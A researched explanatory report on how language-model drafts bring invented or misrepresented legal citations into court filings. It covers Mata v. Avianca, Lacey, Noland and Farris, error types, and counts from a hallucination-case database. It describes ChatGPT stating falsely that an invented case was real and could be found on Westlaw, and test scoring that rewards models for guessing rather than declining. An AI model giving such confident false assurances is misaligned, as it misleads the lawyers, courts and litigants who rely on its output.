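# AI-generated text in courts, contracts and bureaucratic records

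## Why do institutions treat written documents as authoritative?

Courts, businesses and public offices do most of their work through written documents. A judge rules on what the lawyers have filed, a company pays because a contract obliges it to, and a caseworker who has never met a family decides what to do next from the notes in its file. Until recently people wrote nearly all of this text, but language models now draft a growing share of it. These are programs that produce text by predicting likely next words, and the best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The person responsible may check the draft line by line, or nobody may read it before it takes effect. How much harm a bad draft does depends on what the document is used for and why people came to trust documents of that kind.

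### Three jobs of a document

A brief is the written argument a lawyer files to persuade a judge. The lawyer supports it by citing authority, which means court decisions, statutes and other legal sources. The judge can look these up instead of taking the lawyer's word.

Judges and contracting parties use documents to change legal relations. A defendant who may have owed nothing enforceable before a judgment owes the stated sum once the court issues it. Two companies that sign a contract create duties that did not exist the day before, so it makes little sense to ask whether the contract is true.

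Police officers and caseworkers write to preserve facts. An officer writes down what she saw so that a prosecutor or an insurer who was not there can rely on it months later.

The distinction between writing that creates an obligation and writing that records one is very old. In her 1995 article *Reliability and Authenticity*, the archival scholar Luciana Duranti retells the historian Robert-Henri Bautier's account of how early medieval societies made people keep their promises. Under Roman practice, an obligation existed once a notary or public officer had written it down, the parties had signed with a name, a symbol or a cross, and the writer had countersigned. Under Frankish practice, people made the promise aloud before witnesses, using an object such as a piece of wood to symbolize it. The promise was put into writing only if someone later needed proof. The parties or their descendants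 then recounted it to a royal judge, who wrote down the proceedings and added a seal.

Many documents do more than one job. A judgment changes what the parties owe, but the judge also uses it to set out facts and cite authority, and later courts may cite it. The distinction between these jobs matters when the text is wrong. Opposing counsel can expose an invented case in a brief by searching for it. A mistaken judgment generally binds the parties until a court corrects it. A mistake in a police report may be checkable only against a recording, if one exists, and the memories of the people involved.

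### Authentic and reliable

Archivists divide the trustworthiness of a record into reliability and authenticity. In Duranti's definition, a record is reliable when its users can treat it as the fact it stands for. For example, an official who sees a reliable certificate of citizenship treats the holder as a citizen without further inquiry. A record is authentic when it is what it is presented as, meaning that it is not a forgery and nobody has swapped or altered it since it was made.

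In Duranti's account, a document's reliability comes from only two things, complete form and a controlled procedure. Complete form, above all a date and a signature, makes a particular person responsible for the content. A controlled procedure sets rules about who may sign what, who else must record the same fact, and where the paper goes next. Duranti compares two originals of the same memo from a manager to an employee. A reader can safely act on the one that the manager signs and the records office routes, but should verify the one that the manager e-mails directly to the employee without these controls.

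A record can be authentic and still unreliable. If someone writes an electronic message without following any set form or procedure, then seals and time-stamps it, the seal and time stamp show that the sender sent this message, unaltered, at that hour, but not that its contents are correct. Duranti complained that institutions were putting their effort into seals and stamps while the ease of electronic writing had produced "the sloppiest records creation ever", with too many authors, too many duplicates and too much information. She gave no measurements, and offices went on working with e-mail. But her explanation, that writing had become easy faster than anyone had adjusted the procedures around it, applies even more strongly to a program that can write a ten-page report in a minute.

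Two other reasons to trust documents fall outside her definition. First, readers could look up the statute or telephone the witness, and writers who knew this had a reason to be careful. Second, writing took effort. A competent brief used to take a lawyer hours or days, so its existence was some evidence that a person had thought about the case, and lawyers' time limited the number of briefs. No rule of procedure refers to this effort, and it was never a strong guarantee, since form letters and copied boilerplate are much older than language models.

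### How a citation works

Legal citations are the clearest case of text that readers can check. American lawyers write them in a fixed pattern, which the UHD Library, a university library in Houston, explains part by part. In "Reno v. Flores, 507 U.S. 292, 302 (1993)", Reno and Flores are the parties. The case begins on page 292 of volume 507 of "U.S.", the series of US Supreme Court decisions, and the court decided it in 1993. The number 302 is the pinpoint citation, which directs readers to the exact page the writer is relying on. For lower courts, the writer adds the court's name, as in "Curry v. State, 228 S.W.3d 292 (Tex. App.—Waco 2007)".

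The court's name matters because of precedent. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a court that decides a case also makes law for later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that later courts must follow earlier decisions because courts must apply the law and earlier decisions have authority over what the law is. Lawyers call this doctrine stare decisis, "standing by things decided". Whether a decision is binding depends on what the earlier court decided and on that court's rank, and a Texas court of appeals does not bind a judge in Ohio. A lawyer who cites a binding case is telling the judge that another court has already settled the question, so a lawyer who cites an invented case is asking the judge to follow a rule that no court made.

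A fabricated authority is an invented source, such as the decisions that ChatGPT made up and lawyers filed in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous. Misrepresented authority, a real source cited for a claim it does not support, is harder to catch. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and wants to know whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An answer that correctly quotes the 30-day limit in Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) is still wrong, because the next subparagraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A reader who checks only that the rule exists will miss the error. Taranukhin and Shwartz also describe genuine sources that come from the wrong jurisdiction, have been overruled by a later court, or are dissents quoted as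 if they were the law.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

The signature is the support that courts can enforce directly, and the standard American example is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil cases in the federal trial courts. At least one lawyer in the case must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. A self-represented litigant, a person who conducts a case without a lawyer (pro se, in American usage), signs personally. By presenting the paper to the court, the signer certifies four things, to the best of a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

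- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- existing law, or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it, supports the legal contentions;
- the factual contentions have evidence behind them, or the signer has specifically flagged them as likely to have it after further investigation;
- the evidence, or a reasonable lack of information, justifies any denials of fact.

Citing a nonexistent case conflicts with the certification about existing law that a lawyer makes under Rule 11. The court may then impose a sanction, such as a fine, an order to pay the other side's fees or the dismissal of a claim, but the sanction may go no further than is needed to deter repetition. Rule 11 does not cover discovery, the stage at which each side hands over relevant documents, where a separate rule governs signatures.

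*The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) traces lawyers' signatures to English courts in the time of Thomas More, when a signature vouched for little beyond proper form. The idea that it certified good grounds for the claim emerged in the 1800s. Richmond also observes that many lawyers still sign by rote.

The leading illustration of what signers now risk is a 1986 case that involved no computer. Business Guides, a publisher of trade directories, asked a federal court in California for an emergency order against a competitor, alleging that it had copied ten "seeds", false entries that Business Guides planted in its directories to catch copyists. The company's president signed the application, and staff signed sworn statements in support. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the listed businesses and found that nine of the ten listings contained no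 false information. For those nine, identical entries in the competitor's directory showed only that its research was accurate. Nobody doubted that the signed statements were genuine. In Duranti's terms, they were authentic records with false content. The company had made an honest mistake by drawing up its list of seeds without checking which entries were actually wrong.

The trial court dismissed the suit and ordered Business Guides to pay $13,865.66. The competitor, a one-man company working out of a garage, spent two years and thousands of dollars defending itself against a claim that an hour on the telephone would have stopped. In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that good faith was no defence, because Rule 11 sets an objective standard of reasonable inquiry. Justice O'Connor wrote that signing "is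 no longer a meaningless act; it denotes merit", and that the signer cannot delegate the responsibility.

When the opposing party asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the signer of a court filing has 21 days to withdraw or correct it. The signer has no such window when the judge raises the matter unprompted, and Richmond reports that some federal appeals courts therefore require proof of bad faith or something close to it, while others keep the objective standard. A lawyer who sincerely believed that a case invented by a language model was real fares better in the former courts. Rule 11 has no special provision for language models. Its wording dates from 2007, and the U.S. Courts list of rule changes that took effect in December 2025 does not include it.

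### How a language model produces text

A language model learns mainly by practising prediction. In pretraining, the long initial stage, developers adjust the model to get better at predicting each next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe this process as one that "optimizes plausibility, not correctness". A hallucination is false content that the model states as fact.

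Kalai and colleagues' mathematical argument explains which errors to expect. They consider the task of sorting statements, half of them true and half random errors, into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this if a statement counts as valid when the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns that make sorting easy, but strangers' birthdays have no pattern, so sorting them is impossible. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers must be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. These results describe the model as it comes out of pretraining, and they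 hold even if every sentence in the training text is true.

A case citation has a regular form, but the volume and page number of a little-cited decision are nearly arbitrary. A model working from memory should therefore produce the correct form but unreliable details, and academic references show the same pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three chatbots, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different but plausible titles, each with a year and two with the wrong university.

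Later training reduces such errors but does not remove them, partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always answers scores higher than one that sometimes declines. OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model got 24 percent of one set of factual questions right, slightly more than the 22 percent a newer small model got. But o4-mini got 75 percent wrong, compared with only 26 percent for the newer model, which declined to answer about half the time.

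Models have since improved. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in late 2026 on Artificial Analysis's factual-recall test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, answers 79 percent of questions correctly. Its net score of 67, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies that it still answers roughly 12 percent falsely. A year earlier, on an older set of questions, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. Models have also improved on legal questions, but they still make errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models gave false answers to between 58 and 88 percent of questions about federal cases, and notes that hallucinations still appeared in filings by prominent law firms in April 2026. A model that searches a legal database as it drafts depends less on memory, though it can still misread what it finds. A model's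 false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones, so readers can no longer take polish as a sign of care.

### Four ways a machine-drafted document can fail

AI-generated text can be false. A court filing can cite authorities that don't exist or misrepresent real ones, a police report can describe an event that never happened, and a contract can include a term that nobody agreed to. The remedy is to check the text against its sources before relying on it, which is possible only where sources exist.

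A person can sign or issue a machine's draft that nobody has read. Even if the draft is correct, the attestation fails, meaning the signed statement by which a person vouches for a document and accepts the consequences if it is untrue. Until 1993, a signature under Rule 11 expressly certified that the signer had read the paper. According to its note, reprinted in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, the drafting committee removed those words as unnecessary because nobody could meet the other duties without reading the paper.

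A document can lose its provenance, which is the record of who or what wrote it, from what inputs, and who changed it afterwards. Duranti held that users of a record need to know that someone competent made it, within a reasonable time of the events, with a duty or an interest in getting it right. If an officer's report mixes her own recollection with sentences that a model supplied, and no one kept the draft, a defence lawyer cannot tell which parts she remembers, even if the finished file is sealed.

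An institution can receive more AI-generated text than it can check, even if each document looks acceptable and most are accurate. A model cuts the time it takes to write a page far more than the time it takes a person to verify one. The law clerk in the Business Guides case needed an hour to test ten listings. The clerk could do that for one suspicious application, but not for every paper on a judge's docket.

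## How does a false citation get into a court filing?

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), written by the federal judge in the case, reconstructs almost day by day how Mata's lawyers came to file decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge had the lawyers' sworn testimony and the history of what one of them had typed into the chatbot.

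### Mata v. Avianca, step by step

In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to show that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the time limit. Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work, had always practised in state courts. His firm subscribed to neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis, the main commercial databases of American law, and the research service it did use gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from his family and the press, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

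Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue" that the bankruptcy paused the time limit. It produced the conclusion he wanted and general paragraphs about the law, but no cases. He then asked for "case law in support", "specific holdings in federal cases" and "more cases", and ChatGPT invented decisions to match.

In the prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz asked for support and never asked whether the law was on his side. It was not, and Castel dismissed the suit the same day he sanctioned the lawyers, ruling that a bankruptcy does not pause the Convention's time limit. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), another case about invented citations, the California Court of Appeal repeated a bankruptcy court's observation that hallucinations are more likely when little or no real authority fits the request.

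One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the American South. The text names three real judges, one of whom belongs to a different appeals court. It begins with the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, switches without explanation to an Anish Varghese who lost his seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok, describes him as going through two kinds of bankruptcy, and stops without a conclusion. The volume and page given for it fall inside a real decision of another court. Several of the cases it cites do not exist either, and a real one, cited as an authority on bankruptcy, is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct.

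Schwartz had only excerpts of these decisions. He looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it, but the judge could not tell whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one. Schwartz testified that he had supposed the case might be unpublished or under appeal and "just never thought it could be made up."

Schwartz was not entitled to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, his colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filing on March 1, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, listed seven by name, and said the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither man withdrew the filing or any of its citations.

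The court could not find the cases either, and in April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce nine of them. LoDuca got more time by writing that he was on vacation, though Schwartz was the one away. On April 25 LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with copies or excerpts of eight of the decisions attached, including *Varghese*. The lawyers reported that they could not find the ninth, which the *Varghese* text cites.

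On May 4 the judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned, and on May 25 the lawyers admitted for the first time that ChatGPT had supplied the cases. To show that the chatbot had misled him, Schwartz attached screenshots in which he asked it "Is Varghese a real case" and it answered that it was, and that Westlaw and LexisNexis had it. On June 6 he wrote instead that he had asked only after the May 4 order, when he already suspected the case was false, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. He had also written that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but at the hearing on June 8 he conceded that it had been his research.

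Federal courts are split between two standards for sanctions that a judge raises unprompted. The federal appeals court in New York uses the stricter one, which requires subjective bad faith, so sloppy research would not have been enough. Castel found bad faith because Schwartz knew he could not find *Varghese* and avoided confirming that the case did not exist, and because LoDuca swore to the truth of papers without making any inquiry. Schwartz's shifting explanations also counted against him. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the error soon after Avianca objected. He fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

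The invented text kept spreading even among people who knew it was false. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their own brief, then caught the mistake. The judge attached *Varghese* to his order with a watermark forbidding citation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis copied the text into their databases anyway, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with an image.

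### What can be wrong with a citation

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort the errors that courts have found in real filings into five types. Each has turned up in a real dispute:

- The case does not exist. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in C.D. Cal. (2025), the federal trial court for the Central District of California, Lacey's lawyers cited "Booth v. Allstate Ins. Co., 198 Cal.App.3d 1357, 1366 (1989)". Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, searched by reference and by name and found nothing.
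- The name and the reference belong to different cases. The ninth decision in Mata, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, has the name of a real Supreme Court case at volume 516 of "U.S.". The lawyers cited volume 516 of the Federal Reporter, where the page they gave belongs to a case about the Miccosukee Tribe.
- The pinpoint citation is wrong. After Wilner queried a quotation in *Lacey*, the lawyers replaced it with a genuine sentence from the same decision, but cited page 489 for words that appear on page 483.
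- The quotation is altered or invented. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two* quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision on courts' power to punish misconduct, as recognising "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". The sentence sounds right for that case, but it is not in the decision.
- The holding, meaning what the court decided, is misrepresented. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), defence counsel told this federal appeals court that it had reversed an increased sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*. It had upheld the increase.

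The *Varghese* text contains another error like the repeated 516 in *Zicherman*. It cites a case called *In re BDC 56* at volume 330 of the Bankruptcy Reporter, but the real case of that name is in volume 330 of the Federal Reporter. In both citations ChatGPT kept the real name and volume number but gave the wrong series. This fits the account that models reproduce the form of a citation reliably but its arbitrary details badly.

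The five types take very different amounts of work to find. Anyone with a good database can find an invented case, or a name that does not match its reference, within minutes. Finding a false quotation requires searching for the quoted words, and finding a misrepresented holding requires reading and understanding the decision. Wilner placed wrong pinpoints "at the mild end" of the range, since they slow the reader down without misstating the law.

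A judge who looked up *Washington* at the reference given would have found a real decision of her own court on the same sentencing rule. The mismatch between a source and the claim it is cited for can be subtler. Taranukhin and Shwartz describe partial support, where the source backs only a narrower claim.

A misrepresented holding can also do more harm than an invented case, which is usually exposed when a judge looks it up. Wilner was persuaded, "or at least intrigued", by the authorities in Lacey's brief, and discovered the problem when he looked them up and couldn't find them. If the cases had been real and only their holdings misstated, a quick search would have reassured him. The error in *Farris* presented a precedent against the defendant as one in his favour, so a court that trusted the brief would have applied the opposite of its own law. Liu and colleagues also consider misrepresented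 content the type of error most likely to distort legal outcomes.

Lawyers misstated holdings long before chatbots, and Castel cites an earlier case in which a lawyer did so by deleting words from a quotation. An ambitious reading of a precedent can also be legitimate advocacy. According to Taranukhin and Shwartz, a lawyer may argue for an extension of the law if she states the current law accurately, presents the extension as an argument, and discloses the authority against it. A model's draft can fail to meet these conditions without anyone intending it, and a judge may mistake the result for ordinary overstatement.

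### How often language models invent cases

Court cases show how these errors happen but not how often, because nobody counts the accurate drafts. To measure the error rate, Liu and colleagues wrote 92 prompts asking for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented citations, and gave them to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each version had been the default for free users, so it was the one a person without a lawyer would probably have used. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

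Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25 percent of their citations. The best model of mid-2024, a version of GPT-4o, invented 1.23 percent. The rate then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, and the difference between these two models is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These figures include only cases that do not exist and names that do not match their references, not false quotations, wrong pinpoints or misrepresented holdings, so the true error rates are higher.

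These error rates matter because briefs contain many citations. If errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have a 22 percent chance of containing at least one invented case at GPT-4o's best rate, and a 74 percent chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so readers have more to check.

They also cite less familiar cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, so it relied mostly on landmarks that many lawyers would recognise. For one GPT-4o version the median was 105. Liu and colleagues note that less familiar cases may make for better-tailored arguments but are harder to verify. The choice of obscure cases does not explain the rise in invention well, even though models recall rare facts badly. GPT-3.5 cited mostly famous cases and invented the most, while the GPT-4o models ranged widest and invented the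 least.

The experiment tested only one company's models, the newest from late 2025. Scores on general tests of factual recall have improved considerably since then, so current models may well do better than GPT-5.1. The rise in invented cases between 2024 and 2025 is still a reason not to assume that each new model will invent fewer than the last.

### Why tools that search real cases still err

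Legal publishers sell tools that use retrieval-augmented generation instead of depending on a model's memory. The software searches a database of real documents for passages that match the question, then passes them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. Such a tool should rarely make up a case, because it has real ones to work from.

Varun Magesh and colleagues tested tools of this kind that were on sale in 2024 and, according to UNC Law Library, found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent. That is far less reliable than a lawyer would expect of a "research" tool. Both stages of the process can cause these errors.

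The search may return the wrong documents. It finds text on the same subject as the question, but a decision on that subject may come from the wrong court, be out of date, or depend on different facts. Taranukhin and Shwartz describe an example from published audits in which research tools found material on the right bankruptcy topic but overstated what it established about a court's power to hear a case.

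The second stage can fail even when the search succeeds. The language model still writes each sentence itself, so unless the software checks quotations against the source, the words inside quotation marks may be the model's own. In *Farris*, for example, counsel's office had used CoCounsel, the AI tool sold with Westlaw, and every authority in question was genuine. But three quotations in the briefs did not appear in the sources cited for them, and the judges could find no similar wording anywhere else. The briefs also misstated the holdings of two cases. Retrieval seems to have moved the errors from the first of the five types to the last two, which are harder to catch.

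The tools have changed since 2024, but the newer products can still fail in this way. Howe, the lawyer in *Farris*, acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025, though a single case doesn't show how often such failures happen. Liu and colleagues gave 2025 and 2026 models access to a case-law database and asked them to check citations. Nearly all the models caught more than 80 percent of the non-existent cases, but the weaker ones missed about half of the false quotations and misstated holdings.

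### How the errors get past lawyers

A false citation can get into a court filing when a draft passes between law firms and nobody checks it, as happened in *Lacey*, the C.D. Cal. case. Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used AI to generate an outline for a brief. The ABA Journal quotes his later statement that he had relied in part on CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. He sent the outline to K&L Gates, the other firm representing Lacey, whose lawyers worked it into the brief. He did not tell them that AI had produced the research, and they did not ask. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Copeland had used several tools, and the order does not show which of them invented the cases.

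At about 4 p.m. on the day the lawyers filed the brief, Wilner e-mailed them that he could not find two of the authorities. At about 6 p.m. they sent a corrected version without those two, with an e-mail explaining that they had included them "inadvertently". About half a dozen other errors remained. The lawyers also kept a sentence asserting that California courts are especially sceptical of certain claims to secrecy in insurance cases, but replaced its invented source with a decision of the Arizona Supreme Court. They had simply replaced the missing case, although it was a sign that nobody had checked the research. Wilner called this resubmission perhaps the most egregious of their failures and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

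Amir Mostafavi, the lawyer in *Noland*, used ChatGPT to "enhance" his appeal briefs and did not verify the output, according to *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025), which the University of Wisconsin–Madison published. The California Court of Appeal concluded that he had not read the cases he cited. Most of the cases were real, but 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He attributed a phrase about "frivolous litigation tactics" to a decision about a real-estate broker's liability for legal fees, in which neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears.

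A false citation can get into a filing even when a lawyer only asks a chatbot to improve his own prose. When a model rewrites a legal argument, it can add things that persuasive legal arguments usually contain, including quotations. A lawyer who asked for cases would know there were cases to check, but one who asked for edits may expect the substance to stay the same. To catch any additions, he has to compare the new text with the old, which takes up much of the time the tool saved.

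Mostafavi did try to check the text by running it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but they failed to remove the false quotations, according to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. Newer models catch many invented cases when they can search a database, so Mixon, a managing attorney at the court that decided the case, goes too far in concluding that AI cannot verify AI. But asking one chatbot after another whether a brief looks right is a much weaker test, because a well-made false quotation can look like a real one.

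Opposing counsel in *Noland* also missed the fabrications. The California Court of Appeal found them, and noted that the other side seemed to have learned of the problem only from the court's order. Nobody had compared the quotations with the cases before the judges did. In *Mata*, though, Avianca's lawyers had reported the missing cases within two weeks. Courts cannot count on opposing counsel to catch false citations.

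Howe, in *Farris*, put more effort into his brief than the others did. He was a lawyer of 40 years' standing, appointed at public expense to appeal against a drug offender's sentence. He had a staff member upload documents from the trial court to CoCounsel to create a first draft, then worked on the draft for six hours. That was ample time to look up a handful of cases, but he spent it adding to the text. He repeated the process for the reply brief. The judges first suspected AI because the draft still had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results" when he filed it. Howe told the court he was not familiar with the program. The Sixth Circuit held that he had fallen short of his duties by relying on "staff" to supervise the program's output, when he or another lawyer should have done so. It also warned that tools from trusted legal publishers need the same scrutiny as any others.

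Howe trusted a professional product, LoDuca a colleague of 25 years, and the K&L Gates lawyers another law firm. Lawyers have always relied on others, and Castel wrote that good lawyers appropriately take help from juniors, students and databases. This was safer when whoever supplied a citation had usually at least seen the case. Now a colleague may pass on research that no person has looked up, and it looks the same as research that a careful associate spent a day on. Lack of time makes this worse. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers gave it as their reason for not checking AI-generated citations.

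Self-represented litigants have no colleague to rely on, and many do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. They also have fewer means of checking. In Canada, a free public database called CanLII has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could reasonably write that verifying a case takes "a simple search". The United States has no equivalent. Commercial databases are expensive and the free ones have gaps, so when an American searches for a case and finds nothing, the case may be invented, or it may be real but missing from the database.

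## How many fabricated authorities reach courts, and have penalties reduced them?

Nobody knows how many false citations reach the courts, because no court system checks every citation and records the results. The nearest substitute is a count of the rulings in which a judge noticed a problem and wrote about it. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began counting them in April 2025, when he realised how little data there was on hallucinations in legal work. His total was 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

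### What the database counts

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations, and discussed it in more than a passing remark. Not every decision imposed a sanction, and many contain only a warning or an order for a lawyer to explain their conduct. Charlotin also includes, as what he calls a judgment call, some decisions in which someone alleged AI use and the court did not confirm it.

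A false citation stays out of the database if nobody notices it, if the judge doesn't mention it, or if the ruling never appears in a searchable collection. The last reason probably matters a good deal. State courts handle more than 90 percent of American civil litigation, but UNC Law Library reported in June 2026 that only about 340 of the database's 1,058 US cases came from them. This is probably because state rulings are harder to find, not because litigants in state courts are that much more careful. Counts also differed between two commercial publishers that label such decisions for their customers. That month, Lexis had marked 889 and Westlaw 797.

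The total grew from 486 cases in October 2025 to 712 in late December (Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), 1,398 in early May 2026 and 2,184 on October 10. In April 2026, Charlotin said that the rate was still increasing and that he had recently logged ten cases from ten courts in one day (OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026).

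By November the number of cases per quarter had begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The fourth quarter was a little more than half over, so 117 implies a total of about 200. The recent figures will probably also rise, because some cases are added to the database late. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found 2,203 cases in the autumn, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. The other 939 dated from earlier years, but the database had held only 712 cases at the end of the previous December, so about a quarter of the older cases were added after that. Late additions on that scale would shrink the fall during 2026 but probably not erase it.

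Charlotin himself does not think the problem is large. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert.

### Why the count is not a rate

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases of false citations with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 42,000. This understates how common false citations are, because the 955 are only the cases that courts caught and reported, and most of the 40 million never included a brief that cited a precedent. Many were debt or eviction cases that nobody contested.

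A better denominator would be the number of filings that cite legal authority, or the number drafted with a language model. For the numerator, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of those filings, rather than rely on judges' complaints. They would also need a sample from before 2022, because lawyers made citation errors without AI too. Liu and colleagues' citation-checking software found several such errors in older briefs to state supreme courts.

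Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a detector for AI-written text on a random sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged 1 percent of the complaints from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The share may be higher in state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California.

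These estimates depend heavily on the detector. The Stanford researchers got one detector to flag from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints by changing its settings. For their own estimate, they calibrated detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, where the invented cases leave little doubt that someone used AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag people who are not native speakers of English, and that in one test paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent. The objection about false flags has little force against Shah and Levy's federal sample, because their detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. If paraphrasing does hide AI use, the true share is higher than 18 percent.

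People without lawyers started about 39,000 federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year. If only a tenth of them used a language model, that would be nearly 4,000 cases in one year. Yet by October 2026 Charlotin's database had fewer than 900 entries for self-represented litigants in all American courts since 2023. The existing data cannot show whether most AI-assisted filings cited real cases or no cases at all, or whether judges did not flag most of the false ones.

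### Who gets caught

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries. Of these, 885 involved self-represented litigants, 587 involved lawyers, and the rest involved people such as expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026.

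Invented cases are still the most common error in the entries. Of the fifty newest that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, forty involved invented case law, fifteen misrepresented case law and twelve false quotations, with many involving more than one. Over the whole database, a larger share than in the newest fifty cite a real authority for something it does not support, 933 of Demir's 2,203 entries. The true share is probably larger still, because misstated authorities are harder to catch. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, remarked that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). Some filings contain invented facts. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had made up police testimony (The Jerusalem Post,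 *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers behind 114 American cases that the database held in October 2025. Half of the 129 law firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40 percent had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant in 31 percent. Five lawyers appeared more than once, and one family lawyer appeared four times within 30 days.

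Small firms handle a large share of American litigation, so they would fill much of the list even if they were no more careless than large ones. Pfefferkorn has no figures for how many briefs each kind of firm files, so her percentages do not measure risk. Small firms could still plausibly do worse. A lawyer practising alone has no junior colleague to check citations and may lack access to a full legal database, as Schwartz did in *Mata*. Small firms' fabrications may also be caught more often, since their opponents are often large firms with the staff to look up every case.

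Courts identified the AI tool in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. In Vaquill's larger set, a year later, courts named a tool in about a fifth of the lawyers' cases. ChatGPT was still the most common, but between 30 and 40 entries named a product made for lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. A law firm that bans ChatGPT but doesn't check the output of other tools would still risk filing fabricated authorities.

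### The powers judges use

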